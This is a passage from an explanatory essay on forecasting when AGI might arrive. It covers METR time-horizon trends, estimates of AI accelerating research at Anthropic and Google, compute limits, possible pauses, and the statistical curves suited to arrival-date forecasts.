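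Naam compares these horizons with the ones he would predict from benchmark scores. He uses the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score, and a rule of thumb that a five-point gain corresponds to one doubling of METR's 80% horizon. The predicted horizons are 33 times longer than OpenAI's actual horizon and 41 times longer than Google's. The original *AI 2027* scenario was more than 100 times too high.

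Part of the gap arises because METR times newcomers to a project, who may take up to ten times as long as an expert who knows it. Adjusting for the full factor of ten would leave a three- or fourfold gap. That is close to the Redwood researcher's estimate in the spring that horizons were two or three times shorter on AI companies' internal tasks than on METR's.

Even a 33-fold gap is only five doublings, or about two years at five months each. Naam accepts that exponential growth would quickly close such a gap, so his argument depends on his claim that the gap is widening. An 80% horizon of 16 minutes in October 2026 is almost 13 doublings short of a working year. AI would reach a working year by early 2032 if each doubling took five months, but not until mid-2037, beyond Alexander's window, if each took ten.

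The evidence on growth is mixed. Naam relies on the slow rise in OpenAI's 80% horizon from June to October. The Redwood researcher had not seen the gap growing quickly, but wrote months earlier. OpenAI's figures also show fast gains on longer tasks, with success on two- to four-hour tasks rising from 23% in March to 46% in October. Judging by how quickly success falls with task length in OpenAI's data, the 50% horizon doubled roughly twice in those seven months, about as fast as METR's trend.

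AI may therefore be getting better at long tasks without becoming much more reliable on short ones. The staff's choice of tasks could also hide some progress. If they give AI harder work as it improves, its success rate on tasks of a given length will rise more slowly than on a fixed set of tasks.

Other critics doubt that the benchmark's tasks resemble real work. Witkin's *Against the METR graph* cites differences that METR itself lists, including that few of its tasks require careful use of a limited resource and very few penalize mistakes. *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) adds that goals at work can change halfway through a project, and that people may disagree afterwards about whether it went well. Witkin concludes that the chart is almost no evidence about whether AI will replace knowledge workers. That seems too strong, because success on OpenAI's real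 tasks has risen along with METR's horizon, but the differences are a good reason not to treat that horizon as the horizon for a whole job.

The chart may understate what AI can do on some kinds of work. The Redwood researcher estimates that horizons are around 20 times longer than METR's on software tasks that AI can check easily and that need few new ideas. On two very large software projects, where AI could check its progress and correct itself, it did what looked like 3 to 12 months of useful work. On a difficult AI research problem, which required it to pick good ideas, it did between a few days and a little over a week of useful work.

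### AI that speeds up AI research

AI research is also the work most likely to speed up AI progress, through recursive self-improvement. METR examined how far this had gone at Anthropic in an 11-week investigation that ended on 29 October 2026.

According to METR's account, which Mowshowitz quotes, its researchers had scores for unreleased models, records of training compute and algorithmic efficiency, staff surveys and counts of code. They also interviewed about 15 key people. METR then compared how fast Anthropic's models had improved before and after October 2025 on the company's own version of the Epoch index.

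This comparison produced the estimated 1.9-times speed-up, with its interval of 1.5 to 2.8. METR stresses that its 80% figure for AI's share is very uncertain, and thinks other causes played a large part in late 2025. It is confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause. That counts against a strict link between compute and progress, although Whitfill and colleagues' model also includes compute for experiments.

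The staff's own estimates were much higher. According to The Indian Express, users of Anthropic's best internal model said in informal polls that it made them about 12 times as productive on average, double what they had reported for another model a few months earlier. METR gave these answers little weight because people put little effort into them, and because a person who works faster may still have to wait for experiments or for other people.

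Kwa (2026) tried to estimate how much coding agents help researchers from the amount of code the researchers produce. Anthropic's contributors merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–2024. Kwa assumed that the code was as good as before and no wordier, and every model he tried then implied that coding agents had more than doubled a researcher's output. Others at METR disagree with his assumptions and his conclusion.

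Outsiders can't check most of the key evidence because Anthropic redacted it. In KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*, Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish accepts that the redactions make METR's work harder to verify. He defends them, saying the details are commercially sensitive and could help others go faster.

The speed-up has other possible explanations. Naam notes that Anthropic had been behind its rivals and was partly catching up. He also cites the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano, who find that faster growth in spending and other inputs seems to explain much of the speed-up. Their finding can be consistent with METR's, since a company can spend more on experiments or staff without training larger models.

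Google DeepMind, by contrast, found no significant overall acceleration of its own AI research in its October safety report on the Gemini 4 Argon model, according to the Russian news report *Google заявляет о самоулучшающемся ИИ. Собственный отчёт компании не видит ускорения* (2026). The assessment drew on a survey of 12 senior leaders and specialists. AI wrote over 75% of the company's production code, but people still had to change about 88% of proposed code updates. The share that agents handled alone rose from 7.5% in April to 11.9% in September.

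Google's index of 92 tests rose by 0.118 points a month after 1 April 2026, 1.3 times as fast as the earlier rate of 0.091. The difference was not statistically significant. METR considers a factor of 1.3 to 3 plausible for Anthropic, so the companies' results are compatible with a modest speed-up at both or a large one at Anthropic alone. Google attributed Argon's above-trend score to more investment and compute.

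METR's experiments earlier in the year also point to a limited effect. METR introduced a measure called the expenditure horizon, the budget below which AI produces more improvement than human researchers and above which it produces less. The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* describes a test on a public contest to train a small language model as fast as possible. Human contributors had spent about $2,500 for each 1% gain in speed. Six AI models, given up to $10,000 per attempt, had expenditure horizons between zero and $3,300.

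The two best models, GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.8, gained about 1% and 1.5%. They started from a record that people had already improved many times, so few easy gains remained. Newer models have also appeared since. But the result helps explain how AI can write most of a company's code without greatly speeding up its research.

A forecaster must also avoid counting the same speed-up twice. Recent fits to METR's data already include months in which AI helped its developers, so only *further* acceleration should make the forecast date earlier. If the pace doubled again at the start of 2027, the worked example's doubling time would fall to two and a half months, and a working-year horizon would arrive in spring 2028, about fifteen months earlier. METR's public horizons don't yet show the pace doubling.

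### Growth that is faster than exponential

The time horizon could also grow faster without faster research. A person who can work well for a year can usually work well for two, because they notice their mistakes and fix them. If AI learned to do this reliably, task length would no longer limit it and its horizon would be infinite. Steady doubling would never reach an infinite horizon, so the doublings would have to come faster and faster.

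Suppose an AI makes one serious mistake an hour on average, and any mistake it fails to repair ruins the project. If it repairs 90% of them, an unrepaired mistake occurs every 10 hours on average, and the 50% horizon is about 7 hours. Repairing 99% raises the horizon to 69 hours, repairing 99.9% raises it to 690, and repairing all of them removes the limit.

Whether this produces faster-than-exponential growth depends on how the repair rate improves. If it rises by a fixed number of percentage points each year, the horizon soon becomes infinite. If the share of unrepaired mistakes halves at regular intervals instead, the horizon keeps doubling at the same pace. AGI might have an infinite horizon, but we can't infer from this how soon the horizon will start growing faster than the current trend.

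The table shows what happens in the worked example when each doubling takes less time than the one before.

| Time for each doubling | One working year | Ten working years | Infinite horizon |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same as the last | August 2029 | around the end of 2030 | never |
| 5% shorter than the last | January 2029 | November 2029 | mid-2034 |
| 10% shorter than the last | July 2028 | January 2029 | spring 2030 |

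The choice of task-length threshold for AGI matters less as growth accelerates. Raising the threshold from one working year to ten delays AGI by about seventeen months on the steady trend, but by only six if each doubling takes 10% less time than the one before. A demanding definition of AGI is therefore a weaker reason to forecast a late date, as long as the extra demands concern task length. A lack of judgment in AI systems could still cause a long delay.

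A Redwood Research author thinks progress has already begun to accelerate on software tasks that AI can easily check, where mistakes are easiest to find and fix. Partly for this reason, the author in the spring raised their probability that AI would fully automate AI research by the end of 2028 from about 15% to a little under 30%. METR's broader set of tasks shows no such acceleration yet.

### Laws, pauses and voluntary delays

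People can also slow AI down on purpose, and many forecasts leave this out. Alexander assumes no international pause in his June probabilities. Mowshowitz also assumes no effort to slow down, and says the dates would be later if companies or governments acted together.

Some voluntary delays have little effect on AI progress. In November 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that the company had put off pretraining its next model by at least six weeks. The AI Futures Project estimated in December that this would delay dangerous capabilities by a median of 2 to 3 days. Anthropic's smaller-scale research continues, and its delay doesn't stop other companies.

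A coordinated pause could delay AI far more. The AI Futures Project proposed one in July in *AI 2040: Plan A*. Semafor's *View* describes a pause of a couple of years in frontier research, agreed between the United States and China, with measures to catch cheating. Axios' *First look* (2026) reports that the aim is to delay superintelligence, AI far beyond human ability, until 2040. A two-year halt would still leave Alexander's trend date inside his window. If the plan also delayed AGI to the late 2030s, its arrival would fall in the slow scenario.

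Semafor's columnist thought the plan read "a bit like a fairy tale" because it needs world leaders to put aside politics and greed. Amodei called for slower development in September, and OpenAI, Google DeepMind and SpaceXAI backed the call. In the same month, US congressman Ro Khanna announced a bill to ban self-improving AI, according to the Russian report on Google. But President Trump and Jensen Huang of the chip company Nvidia disagreed with Amodei's call, so a binding pause faces powerful opposition.

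A forecaster can add the chance of a pause to an existing forecast. Suppose someone gives AGI a 67% chance of arriving by early 2036 if nobody intervenes, and sees a 15% chance that a pause pushes it past that date. The chance of arrival by then falls to 57% (67% × 85%). Anyone comparing published forecasts should therefore check whether each includes the chance of a pause, which alone could account for a ten-point difference.

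### How the causes interact

The number of months each cause adds or subtracts depends on the other causes. A slowdown in compute around 2028 would delay AI's arrival only slightly if AI had nearly reached the threshold by then, but much more if progress had fallen behind. The table varies the worked example's pace from the start of 2027, then halves each pace at the start of 2028 to represent a compute limit.

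| Doubling time from 2027 | Working-year horizon, no compute limit | With compute limit from 2028 | Delay from the limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.5 months (AI speeds up research) | spring 2028 | August 2028 | 3 months |
| 5 months (trend continues) | August 2029 | March 2031 | 19 months |
| 7 months (reinforcement learning gains run out) | August 2030 | spring 2033 | 31 months |

The compute limit widens the gap between the fastest and slowest cases from a little over two years to more than four and a half, mostly by delaying the slowest case. A forecaster who expects compute to run short should therefore spread the slow scenario over later dates and reconsider how much probability to give it.

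The causes also influence one another. Useful AI brings in revenue that pays for more compute, so fast progress can delay the slowdown in compute growth. If AI disappoints in real work, revenue may fall short and compute growth may slow earlier than planned. A forecaster who treats disappointing products and scarce compute as independent risks will underestimate the chance of both.

Other effects could slow progress. Rapid progress gives governments more reason to intervene, and METR's findings at Anthropic have already added to public concern. AI researchers would also need compute for their experiments, so a shortage of chips could stop cheap AI labour from speeding up research much. An early arrival is therefore most likely if research speeds up strongly in 2027, before a chip shortage or government intervention slows it.

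### Which way forecasters lean

A commenter in one forum discussion of AI trends thought progress was more likely to slow down than speed up by 2027, compared with the 2024–2025 trend. They distrusted METR's trend line because it was noisy, covered only about two years without the earliest models, and didn't measure what people most care about. But they still thought slower, unchanged and faster progress each deserved substantial probability. Their lean towards a slowdown has matched METR's public time horizons fairly well so far.

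METR's work at Anthropic led others to expect faster progress. Todd extrapolated Anthropic's internal data and projected that Claude would lead the company's research by mid-2027 and could almost fully automate it by the end of that year. Staff at Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind who spoke to the consultancy Gladstone AI in October expected full recursive self-improvement to begin within 3 to 12 months. They know more than outsiders about unreleased models, but staff also rated their own productivity gains far above the speed-up METR measured.

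Mowshowitz falls between these views. He puts the chance that AI able to fully automate AI research arrives in 2027 at somewhat less than 50%, and would be surprised, though not shocked, if nothing close to it existed by the end of 2028. He warns against both plans that assume it will arrive in 2027 and plans that need it to arrive later. Naam's data give the strongest reason to doubt that it will arrive even by the end of 2028, since an AI that is reliable only on tasks of a few minutes still needs people to direct most of its research.

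## Whether arrival dates follow a bell curve

Weights on slow, on-trend and fast progress do not determine how to spread the probability over individual years, so a forecaster also needs a curve. One of Alexander's readers objected in February that arrival dates do not follow a bell curve, and the reader was right for nearly any forecast of AGI. Curves with the same median can give anything from under 1% to about 14% for the chance of waiting more than 25 years.

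### What a bell curve implies

Statisticians call the bell curve a normal distribution. Its height at a wait of *t* years is:

height = exp(−(*t* − *m*)² ÷ 2σ²) ÷ (σ√(2π))

Here *m* is the middle of the curve, which is its mode, median and mean. The standard deviation, σ, sets the width, and about two-thirds of the probability lies within one σ of *m*.

Anyone who uses this curve accepts that AGI is as likely to come five years before the middle date as five years after it, and that dates far from the middle are very unlikely. The chance of AGI arriving more than 2σ after the middle date is 2.3%, and the chance of more than 4σ is about 1 in 30,000. The curve also has no earliest date, so some of its probability always falls in the past.

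There is still a reasonable argument for a bell curve. The total length of many independent stages of similar size tends towards one, even if the length of each stage doesn't, because slow and quick stages partly cancel out. The worked example has 8.4 doublings to go. If each takes five months on average, with a standard deviation of two months, the total averages 42 months, with a standard deviation of only about six months.

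The assumption that doublings are independent is weak. The same companies produce successive doublings with much the same chips and methods, so whatever slows one doubling will probably slow the next. Farmer and Lafond found such runs of good and bad years in the costs of other technologies. If every doubling were slow or fast by the same amount, the differences would not cancel out. The standard deviation of the total time would be 17 months instead of six, and its distribution would have the same shape as the forecaster's uncertainty about a single doubling.

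### Why the late side is longer

If the trend points to AGI in 3.5 years, AGI can arrive at most 3.5 years earlier than that, but it could arrive decades later. A bell curve is symmetric, so unless it is narrow, it gives substantial probability to dates that have already passed. Suppose a forecaster thinks AGI is 50% likely within 4 years and 90% likely within 14.4. The bell curve that fits those two estimates has a standard deviation of 8.1 years and puts 31% of its probability in the past.

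Deleting the impossible dates from the curve and scaling up the rest moves the median from 4 years to 7.2, so the curve no longer matches what the forecaster believes.

The same problem arises with real forecasts. In August 2026, Brendan Halstead of the AI Futures Project gave an Automated Coder a 60% chance of arriving by January 2030 and an 80% chance by January 2035. A bell curve fitted to these two figures would put 44% of its probability before the day he published them.

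The arithmetic of growth also lengthens the late side. The wait is the number of doublings left divided by the number per year, so equal changes in the rate don't produce equal changes in the date:

| Doublings per year | Time per doubling | Wait for 8.4 doublings |
|---|---|---|
| 3.6 | 3.3 months | 2.3 years |
| 2.4 | 5 months | 3.5 years |
| 1.2 | 10 months | 7.0 years |

Speeding up progress by 1.2 doublings a year brings AGI forward by 14 months, but slowing it by the same amount delays AGI by 42 months. So a forecaster whose uncertainty about the rate is symmetric will have a lopsided forecast of the arrival date.

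Expressing the uncertainty in doubling times can remove the lopsidedness only when errors are small. If the doubling time is equally likely to be 2.5 or 7.5 months, the wait is equally likely to be 1.75 or 5.25 years, which is symmetric around 3.5. But a doubling time can't fall below zero, and it can rise without limit if progress stalls, so wide uncertainty about it has to be lopsided too.

A slow trend also magnifies every other error. If the forecaster is unsure of the threshold by one doubling, the arrival date is uncertain by five months at the current pace and ten months at half that pace. In a comment thread about its model, the AI Futures Project gave a similar explanation for the long late tail of its forecasts, saying that computing power and the number of researchers grow more slowly in later years, which spreads the uncertainty over more time. The group added that, for the same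 reason, evidence for later dates could make it less sure of the date.

### Multiplied errors and the lognormal curve

If errors multiply instead of adding up, the result is a lognormal distribution, in which the logarithm of the wait follows a bell curve:

wait = *m* × e^(σ*Z*)

*Z* is a random number from a bell curve with a mean of zero and a standard deviation of one, and *m* is the median wait. The resulting curve for arrival dates gives no probability to dates in the past. Waiting at least twice as long as the median is just as likely as waiting at most half as long.

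A lognormal distribution fits trend forecasts fairly naturally, because the wait is the number of doublings left multiplied by the time each takes, and both are uncertain. Suppose a forecaster is 80% sure of the number of doublings to within a factor of 1.7, and of the doubling time to within a factor of 1.9. If the errors are independent, the wait is 80% likely to be within a factor of 2.3 of the median. For a median of 3.5 years, that means between about 1.5 and 8 years.

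The mode, median and mean move further apart as uncertainty widens. The mode is *m* × e^(−σ²) and the mean is *m* × e^(σ²/2). With a median *m* of 4 years and σ equal to 1, the most likely arrival date is 1.5 years away, but there is a 16% chance that AGI arrives by then. The mean is 6.6 years, and the 80% interval runs from 1.1 to 14.4 years.

The lognormal still treats the wait as equally likely to double or halve, which may be wrong. Progress could stall for ten years, which would multiply a 3.5-year wait by almost four. For a speed-up to divide that wait by four, AGI would have to arrive within eleven months.

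### A noisy trend that crosses a line

Another approach starts from the trend itself. Imagine that the logarithm of AI's ability rises at a steady average rate but is pushed up and down by chance along the way, and that AGI arrives when it first reaches the threshold. The waiting time then follows an inverse Gaussian distribution:

height = *a* ÷ (σ√(2π*t*³)) × exp(−(*a* − μ*t*)² ÷ 2σ²*t*)

The distance to the threshold is *a*, the average yearly progress (the drift) is μ, and σ is the size of the yearly noise. The mean wait is *a* ÷ μ, the same as the trend date. The curve's lopsidedness, measured by its skewness, is:

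skewness = 3σ ÷ √(*a*μ)

In the worked example, *a* is 8.4 doublings and μ is 2.4 doublings a year. Farmer and Lafond's ratio of 0.76 would make σ about 1.8, which gives the arrival time a skewness of 1.2, compared with zero for a bell curve. The mode is 2.7 years, the median 3.2 and the mean 3.5, with an 80% interval from 2.0 to 5.4 years.

The median arrival date comes before the trend date because progress can by chance be faster than the trend for a while, so that AI crosses the threshold early, and an early crossing still counts if progress then slows. When progress is noisy, a forecaster who uses the trend date as the median therefore sets it slightly too late, here by about three months.

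The inverse Gaussian comes close to a bell curve when drift is large compared with noise. With the same drift and noise, a threshold four times as far away halves the skewness, because good and bad years have longer to cancel out. A bell curve might therefore seem to suit distant dates best.

That holds only if the forecaster knows the drift. Over a long wait, an error in the drift outweighs the noise, as in Farmer and Lafond's formula. The spread between METR's fits, from 89 to 196 days per doubling, creates much more doubt about the date than a bad year or two. At the extreme, the drift might fall to zero. Noise alone would then eventually carry AI over the threshold, but the late tail would be so heavy that the mean wait would be infinite.

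### The chance of arrival in each year

Instead of drawing a curve over dates, a forecaster can ask how likely AGI is in the next year if it has not arrived yet. This is the hazard rate. If it is constant at *h*, the waiting time follows an exponential distribution:

chance of arrival within *t* years = 1 − e^(−*ht*)

If AI has the same chance of arriving each year, a median of 4 years requires that chance to be about 16%. The most likely arrival time is then now, and the expected remaining wait stays the same however many years pass. This would suit a technology that depends on one lucky discovery, but it fits a trend badly because a system far below the threshold today is very unlikely to cross it tomorrow.

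A bell curve's hazard rate also keeps rising, so the longer AGI is overdue, the shorter the expected remaining wait. Suppose the curve is centred 3.5 years from now with a standard deviation of one year. Once AGI is three years overdue, the expected remaining wait is only three and a half months. A sensible person whose forecast was already wrong by three years would start to doubt the forecast. Under the lognormal with a median of 4 years and σ of 1, ten years without AGI would instead lengthen the median remaining wait from 4 years to 5.3.

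Davidson (2021), in *Semi-informative priors over AI timelines*, built a forecast around this kind of doubt. He imagined someone who went into isolation in 1956, when AI research began, and learned only how much effort went into the field each year and that AGI had not arrived. Each year is a trial with the same chance of success, but nobody knows what that chance is. Every failure is a reason to think it is lower:

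chance of success in the next trial = *v* ÷ (*v*/*p* + *n*)

In this formula, *p* is the chance the forecaster gave to the first trial and *n* is the number of failures since. The number of "virtual successes", *v*, represents how firmly the forecaster holds the starting estimate. In an example from Epoch AI's *Grokking "Semi-informative priors over AI timelines"* (2022), the chance starts at 1 in 100, and 100 failures cut it to 1 in 200 with one virtual success, but only to 1 in 110 with ten.

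Setting *p* to one half and *v* to one gives Laplace's rule of succession, a classic formula for estimating the probability of an event one knows nothing about. Starting from the end of 2020, the rule gives a 20% probability of AGI by 2036. But in 1956 it would have given a 50% probability of AGI within a year and 91% within ten years.

To avoid this, Davidson chose a much lower starting chance, based on how often researchers had succeeded with other ambitious technologies and how rare transformative inventions are. He favoured values between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100 per calendar year. If the starting chance is 1 in 300, the 64 years of failure up to 2020 reduce it only to 1 in 364, and AGI has a 4% chance of arriving by 2036. Six decades of failure are weak evidence against AGI in the near future, so a forecaster who thinks it very unlikely must have thought so from the start.

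With one virtual success, the curve has a simple form:

chance of arrival within *x* years = *x* ÷ (*c* + *x*)

The constant *c* is the median wait. Alexander's version of Lindy's law, which estimates how long a trend will last, is the same curve with *c* equal to seven. The curve has a very long tail. If the median is 4 years, the cumulative probability takes 36 years to reach 90%.

The chance of AGI by 2036 is higher if a trial is an amount of effort instead of a year. It rises from 4% to 8% when each 1% increase in the researcher-years spent on AI so far counts as a trial, and to 15% when each 1% increase in the computing power used for the largest AI system does. Davidson expected both to grow quickly, so a few years would contain many trials. A year in which computing power triples contains about 110 trials, compared with 24 in a year of 27% growth, so the chance of AGI that year would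 be more than four times as high.

Davidson's central estimate, which combines the three kinds of trial, was an 8% chance by 2036, with a plausible range of 1% to 18%. Epoch AI calculates that his curve reaches 10% around 2044 and 50% only after 2100. As of 2026, these dates look far too late, though his description of how failure should change a forecast has held up better. He deliberately left out everything known about how capable AI was. He meant the result as a starting point for people to update, and AI's progress since 2021 justifies a very large update.

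### Several steps in a row

If AGI needs several breakthroughs one after another, each with its own constant hazard rate, the total wait follows a gamma distribution:

height ∝ *t*^(*k*−1) × e^(−*t*/θ)

In this model, AI arrives after *k* breakthroughs, each taking θ years on average. With one breakthrough, the curve is exponential. The skewness is 2 ÷ √*k*, so it is 1 with four breakthroughs, and with dozens the curve looks much like a bell. This is again the argument from many independent stages, but the formula also shows how many stages are needed for the curve to come close to a bell.

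Researchers also use the gamma curve simply because it is flexible and starts at zero. In *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues asked each AI researcher in their 2023 survey for three points, such as the years by which AI had a 10%, 50% and 90% chance of outperforming humans at every task. They fitted a gamma curve to each person's answers and averaged the curves. The averaged curve gave a 10% chance by 2027 and a 50% chance by 2047.

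A constant chance of just under 3% a year from late 2023 would produce almost the same two dates. So the first half of the combined forecast looks like the work of people who thought AGI could come at any time, with no trend date in mind. Each respondent may still have had such a date in mind, because averaging forecasts that peak in different years produces a flatter curve.

The way Grace and colleagues worded the question probably affected the results more than the choice of curve did. The median wait was 17 years when they gave respondents probabilities and asked for years, but 34 years when they gave years and asked for probabilities. A gamma curve also has to reach 100% eventually, so it cannot represent the view that AGI may never arrive.

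### A hump followed by a long tail

None of these curves quite matches a common view of AI, in which AGI arrives either while money, chips and research effort are growing very fast, or much later. If growth in those inputs slows around 2030, the hazard rate will rise until then and drop afterwards. The figures below are invented.

| Year | Chance of arrival if AGI has not arrived before | Probability of arrival in the year |
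|---|---|---|
| 2027 | 5% | 5.0% |
| 2028 | 10% | 9.5% |
| 2029 | 15% | 12.8% |
| 2030 | 20% | 14.5% |
| 2031 | 4% | 2.3% |
| Each later year | 4% | falling slowly from 2.2% |

The forecast's most likely year for AGI to arrive is 2030, and its median is late 2034. The cumulative probability reaches 75% in 2051 and 90% in 2074. The forecaster considers AGI more likely to arrive in 2030 than in 2031 to 2035 combined, but thinks it will probably not have arrived by the end of 2030.

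If 2030 passes without AGI, the median remaining wait becomes 17 years. The forecaster expected early arrival because inputs were growing rapidly, and in this scenario that growth has ended, so it would be a mistake to assume a short delay and move the whole peak to 2032.

The evidence on compute makes this shape plausible, but the drop in the hazard rate could be less sharp. Companies would keep the chips they had already bought, and algorithms would keep improving, though more slowly. A smaller drop would bring the late dates forward considerably. For example, raising the annual chance after the drop from 4% to 8% moves the date by which arrival is 90% likely from 2074 to 2052.

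### Room for "never"

A forecaster may also want to reserve some probability that AGI never arrives, because it proves impossible, governments ban it permanently, or a catastrophe ends research. Davidson started with a 10% to 20% probability that AGI is impossible. Each year without AGI raises that probability a little, since such a year is certain if AGI is impossible but not if it is possible. With his 1-in-300 starting chance, 64 years without AGI raise 10% to about 12%.

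The table adds a chance of "never" to the lognormal curve with a median of 4 years and σ of 1.

| Probability of "never" | 50% likely by | 90% likely by |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 4.0 years | 14.4 years |
| 5% | 4.3 years | 20 years |
| 10% | 4.6 years | no date |
| 20% | 5.5 years | no date |

A small chance that AGI never arrives barely moves the median arrival date, but it leaves the mean undefined. Someone who gives "never" a probability of 10% or more can't name a date by which AGI is 90% likely, and someone who gives it more than 50% has no median either. If asked for a date anyway, they may give one that assumes AGI does arrive, without saying so, which makes their forecast look earlier than it is.

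AI's progress since 2021 has made it harder to argue that advanced AI is impossible, since AI already does many tasks that people once cited as proof of its limits. A permanent ban or a catastrophe could prevent advanced AI even if it is possible, so this progress is no reason to lower the probability of either and may be a reason to raise it. The AI Futures Project's forecasts and Alexander's exclude some or all of these cases by assumption.

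### How wide published forecasts are

The philosopher Toby Ord collected several forecasts in Forethought's *Broad Timelines*, published in early 2026. The best documented was Daniel Kokotajlo's forecast of when AI would be at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. The most likely year was 2028, with a 27% chance of arrival by then. The median was 2030, and the 80% interval ran from 2027 to some time after 2050.

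Kokotajlo has a reputation for expecting AGI soon, but he gave a 10% chance that it was more than about 25 years away. A bell curve can't fit all his estimates, because one with his median and his 10% chance of arrival within a year would put the chance of arrival by 2033 at 90%.

The other curves come closer. All of those below have a median of 4 years.

| Curve | 10% likely by | 90% likely by | Chance of waiting over 25 years |
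|---|---|---|---|
| Bell curve, σ = 8.1 years | 6.4 years ago | 14.4 years | 0.5% |
| Constant hazard rate | 7 months | 13.3 years | 1.3% |
| Lognormal, σ = 1 | 1.1 years | 14.4 years | 3.3% |
| Falling hazard rate, *x* ÷ (4 + *x*) | 5 months | 36 years | 14% |
| Kokotajlo, early 2026 | about 1 year | about 25 years | about 10% |

The lognormal matches Ord's early dates but not his late ones, while the curve with a steadily falling hazard rate puts too much probability in the first few months. Ord's own hazard rate seems to rise and then fall, in a gentler version of the hump with a long tail. He divides his forecast by US presidential term, with 28% in the current term, 35% in the next, 13% in the one after and 24% later. If AGI has not arrived by the start of each period, those shares imply a chance of about 11% a year until January 2029, 15% a year in the next term and 10% a year in the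 one after. From 2037 until the early 2050s, the chance is about 6% a year.

Ord's own forecast is wider. His median is 2038, a wait of 12 years, for AI that could take over the world if misaligned and that doubles the rate of scientific and technological progress. His 80% interval runs from 3 to 100 years. The near end is a quarter of the median wait and the far end is more than eight times it, so his late tail is also longer than a lognormal's.

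Ord argues that everyone's forecast should look roughly like this. Well-informed people disagree widely, and someone with a narrow range must think those who disagree are very unlikely to have a better view. Many well-informed people are also uncertain. In 2023, Kokotajlo, Cotra and Ege Erdil of Epoch AI gave very different median dates for when AI could replace 99% of fully remote jobs, but their curves had the same shape and overlapped a good deal. He suggests that averaging the three would be a reasonable approach.

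The first part of his argument is weaker than it looks, because some of the disagreement is about what people are forecasting. Ord's transformative AI, Kokotajlo's milestone and the replacement of remote workers are all different. People should respond to disagreement over definitions by defining their terms. It doesn't justify widening a forecast for a milestone that is already well defined. Several of the estimates he cites also date from 2023 or earlier, when there was much less evidence about the pace of progress.

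His second point holds up better, and he usefully infers from it that some people who seem to disagree may only be describing different parts of the same curve. If one person stresses that AGI could arrive within a few years and another says it will more likely take ten or twenty, both are right on Ord's own forecast. A forum reply, *broad timelines*, accepts the uncertainty and does not challenge the forecast, but argues that most people should still plan for early dates because their work has more influence if AI arrives soon.

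Forecasts that spread probability over many years can still change quickly. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) responded in November to METR's findings at Anthropic. Depending on the forecaster, they gave a 35% to 65% chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work would arrive before 2028 if nobody deliberately slowed development. Early in the year, Kokotajlo had given this milestone only about a 10% chance of arriving by some point in 2027.

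The update also shows that a forecast with a wide range of dates can still allow too little uncertainty about what drives them. Lifland and colleagues took METR's report to mean that AI was speeding up progress by a factor of 1.7. Less than three months earlier, Kokotajlo's version of their model, the most aggressive one, had put the chance of a speed-up that large by November below 4%. This could be chance, or METR's estimate could be wrong, but the model's early tail may also have been too thin. Readers would not have seen that from an 80% interval stretching past 2050. Mowshowitz, who thinks the new dates go somewhat too far, notes that small changes in how fast AI accelerates can greatly change when things happen.

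### When people quote a mode as a median

The best-known case of people confusing a mode with a median involves *AI 2027*, a scenario by Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues (2025). In November 2025 they added a note explaining that 2027 had been their modal year and their medians were somewhat later. The announcement on Alexander's blog, Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027*, was subtitled "Or maybe 2028, it's complicated", but many readers remembered only the scenario's title.

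When the AI Futures Project published a new model at the end of 2025, several newspapers reported that its forecast had moved much later. According to the group's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027*, The Guardian, The Independent, The Washington Post and the Daily Mirror compared the mode of the old forecast with the new model's date under "median parameters". This third statistic comes from setting every input to its median and running the model once.

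The arrival date calculated from median parameters need not equal the median of the forecast. Suppose AGI requires two independent stages in sequence, each with a lognormal wait whose median is 2 years and whose σ is 1. Adding the two medians gives 4 years, but the median of the total wait is about 4.9 years, because a long delay in either stage adds more time than a quick stage can save.

The newspapers had also mistakenly presented results based on Eli Lifland's inputs, which the website showed by default, as Kokotajlo's view. The AI Futures Project accepted some of the blame because it had not displayed its old medians or its new mode very prominently.

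In a like-for-like comparison, Kokotajlo's median for AGI moved back about two and a half years, from 2028 when the scenario came out to December 2030 as of January 2026. A reader of the AI Futures Project's blog, who had seen a four-year delay from 2027 to 2031, wrote that they trusted the group somewhat less because of it.

In November 2025, the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus wrote in *The AI 2027 doomsday scenario has officially been postponed* that Kokotajlo now agreed with him that AGI probably wouldn't arrive this decade. That was a fair reading of a median around 2030. But Marcus went further and declared that AGI was not coming in President Trump's second term. He has his own reasons for thinking so, but the change in Kokotajlo's forecast doesn't support that claim, because a few months later Kokotajlo still gave a 28% chance of AGI arriving in that term.

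In a piece published by Forethought, Ord warns that the same thing will happen again when 2027 ends. He writes that most people treat a named year as the point when they can complain that the event hasn't happened. If someone had summed up Kokotajlo's early-2026 forecast as "four years", almost everyone would have taken it to mean "three to five". Forecasters could prevent most of these misunderstandings by defining the event, giving the dates by which they think it has a 10%, 50% and 90% chance of happening, and stating the probability that it never happens.

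### When a bell curve is good enough

The choice of curve hardly matters when the range of likely dates is short compared with the wait. With a median wait of 4 years and a standard deviation of about ten months, the 80% interval is 3.0 to 5.0 years on a bell curve and 3.1 to 5.2 on the matching lognormal, and almost none of the bell curve falls in the past. As a rough rule, the bell curve is safe when the standard deviation is under a quarter of the median wait and misleading when it is more than half.

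To get a range that narrow, a forecaster needs to know the rate of progress well and have a firm threshold. Kwa and colleagues' forecast of when AI will reach a one-month time horizon meets both conditions. Its 80% interval is about two years wide for a date just over four years away, and a bell curve describes it well.

A bell curve would not describe the date of AGI, because both the future trend and the threshold are in doubt. A forecaster could reasonably use one for arrival within the on-trend scenario and a different curve for the slow scenario, where the possible dates span decades.

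## Combining the scenarios into one forecast and revising it

After drawing a curve of arrival dates for each of the three scenarios, a forecaster usually combines them into a mixture, which is the average of the curves weighted by the scenarios' probabilities. New evidence can then change the weights, the curves or both.

### From three curves to one

The procedure has six steps:

1. Fix the threshold and the trend, and calculate the trend date.
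2. Decide how far progress can stray from the trend and still count as on it.
3. Draw a curve of arrival dates for each scenario, as if that scenario were certain.
4. Give the scenarios weights that sum to one. If AGI might never arrive, "never" needs a weight too.
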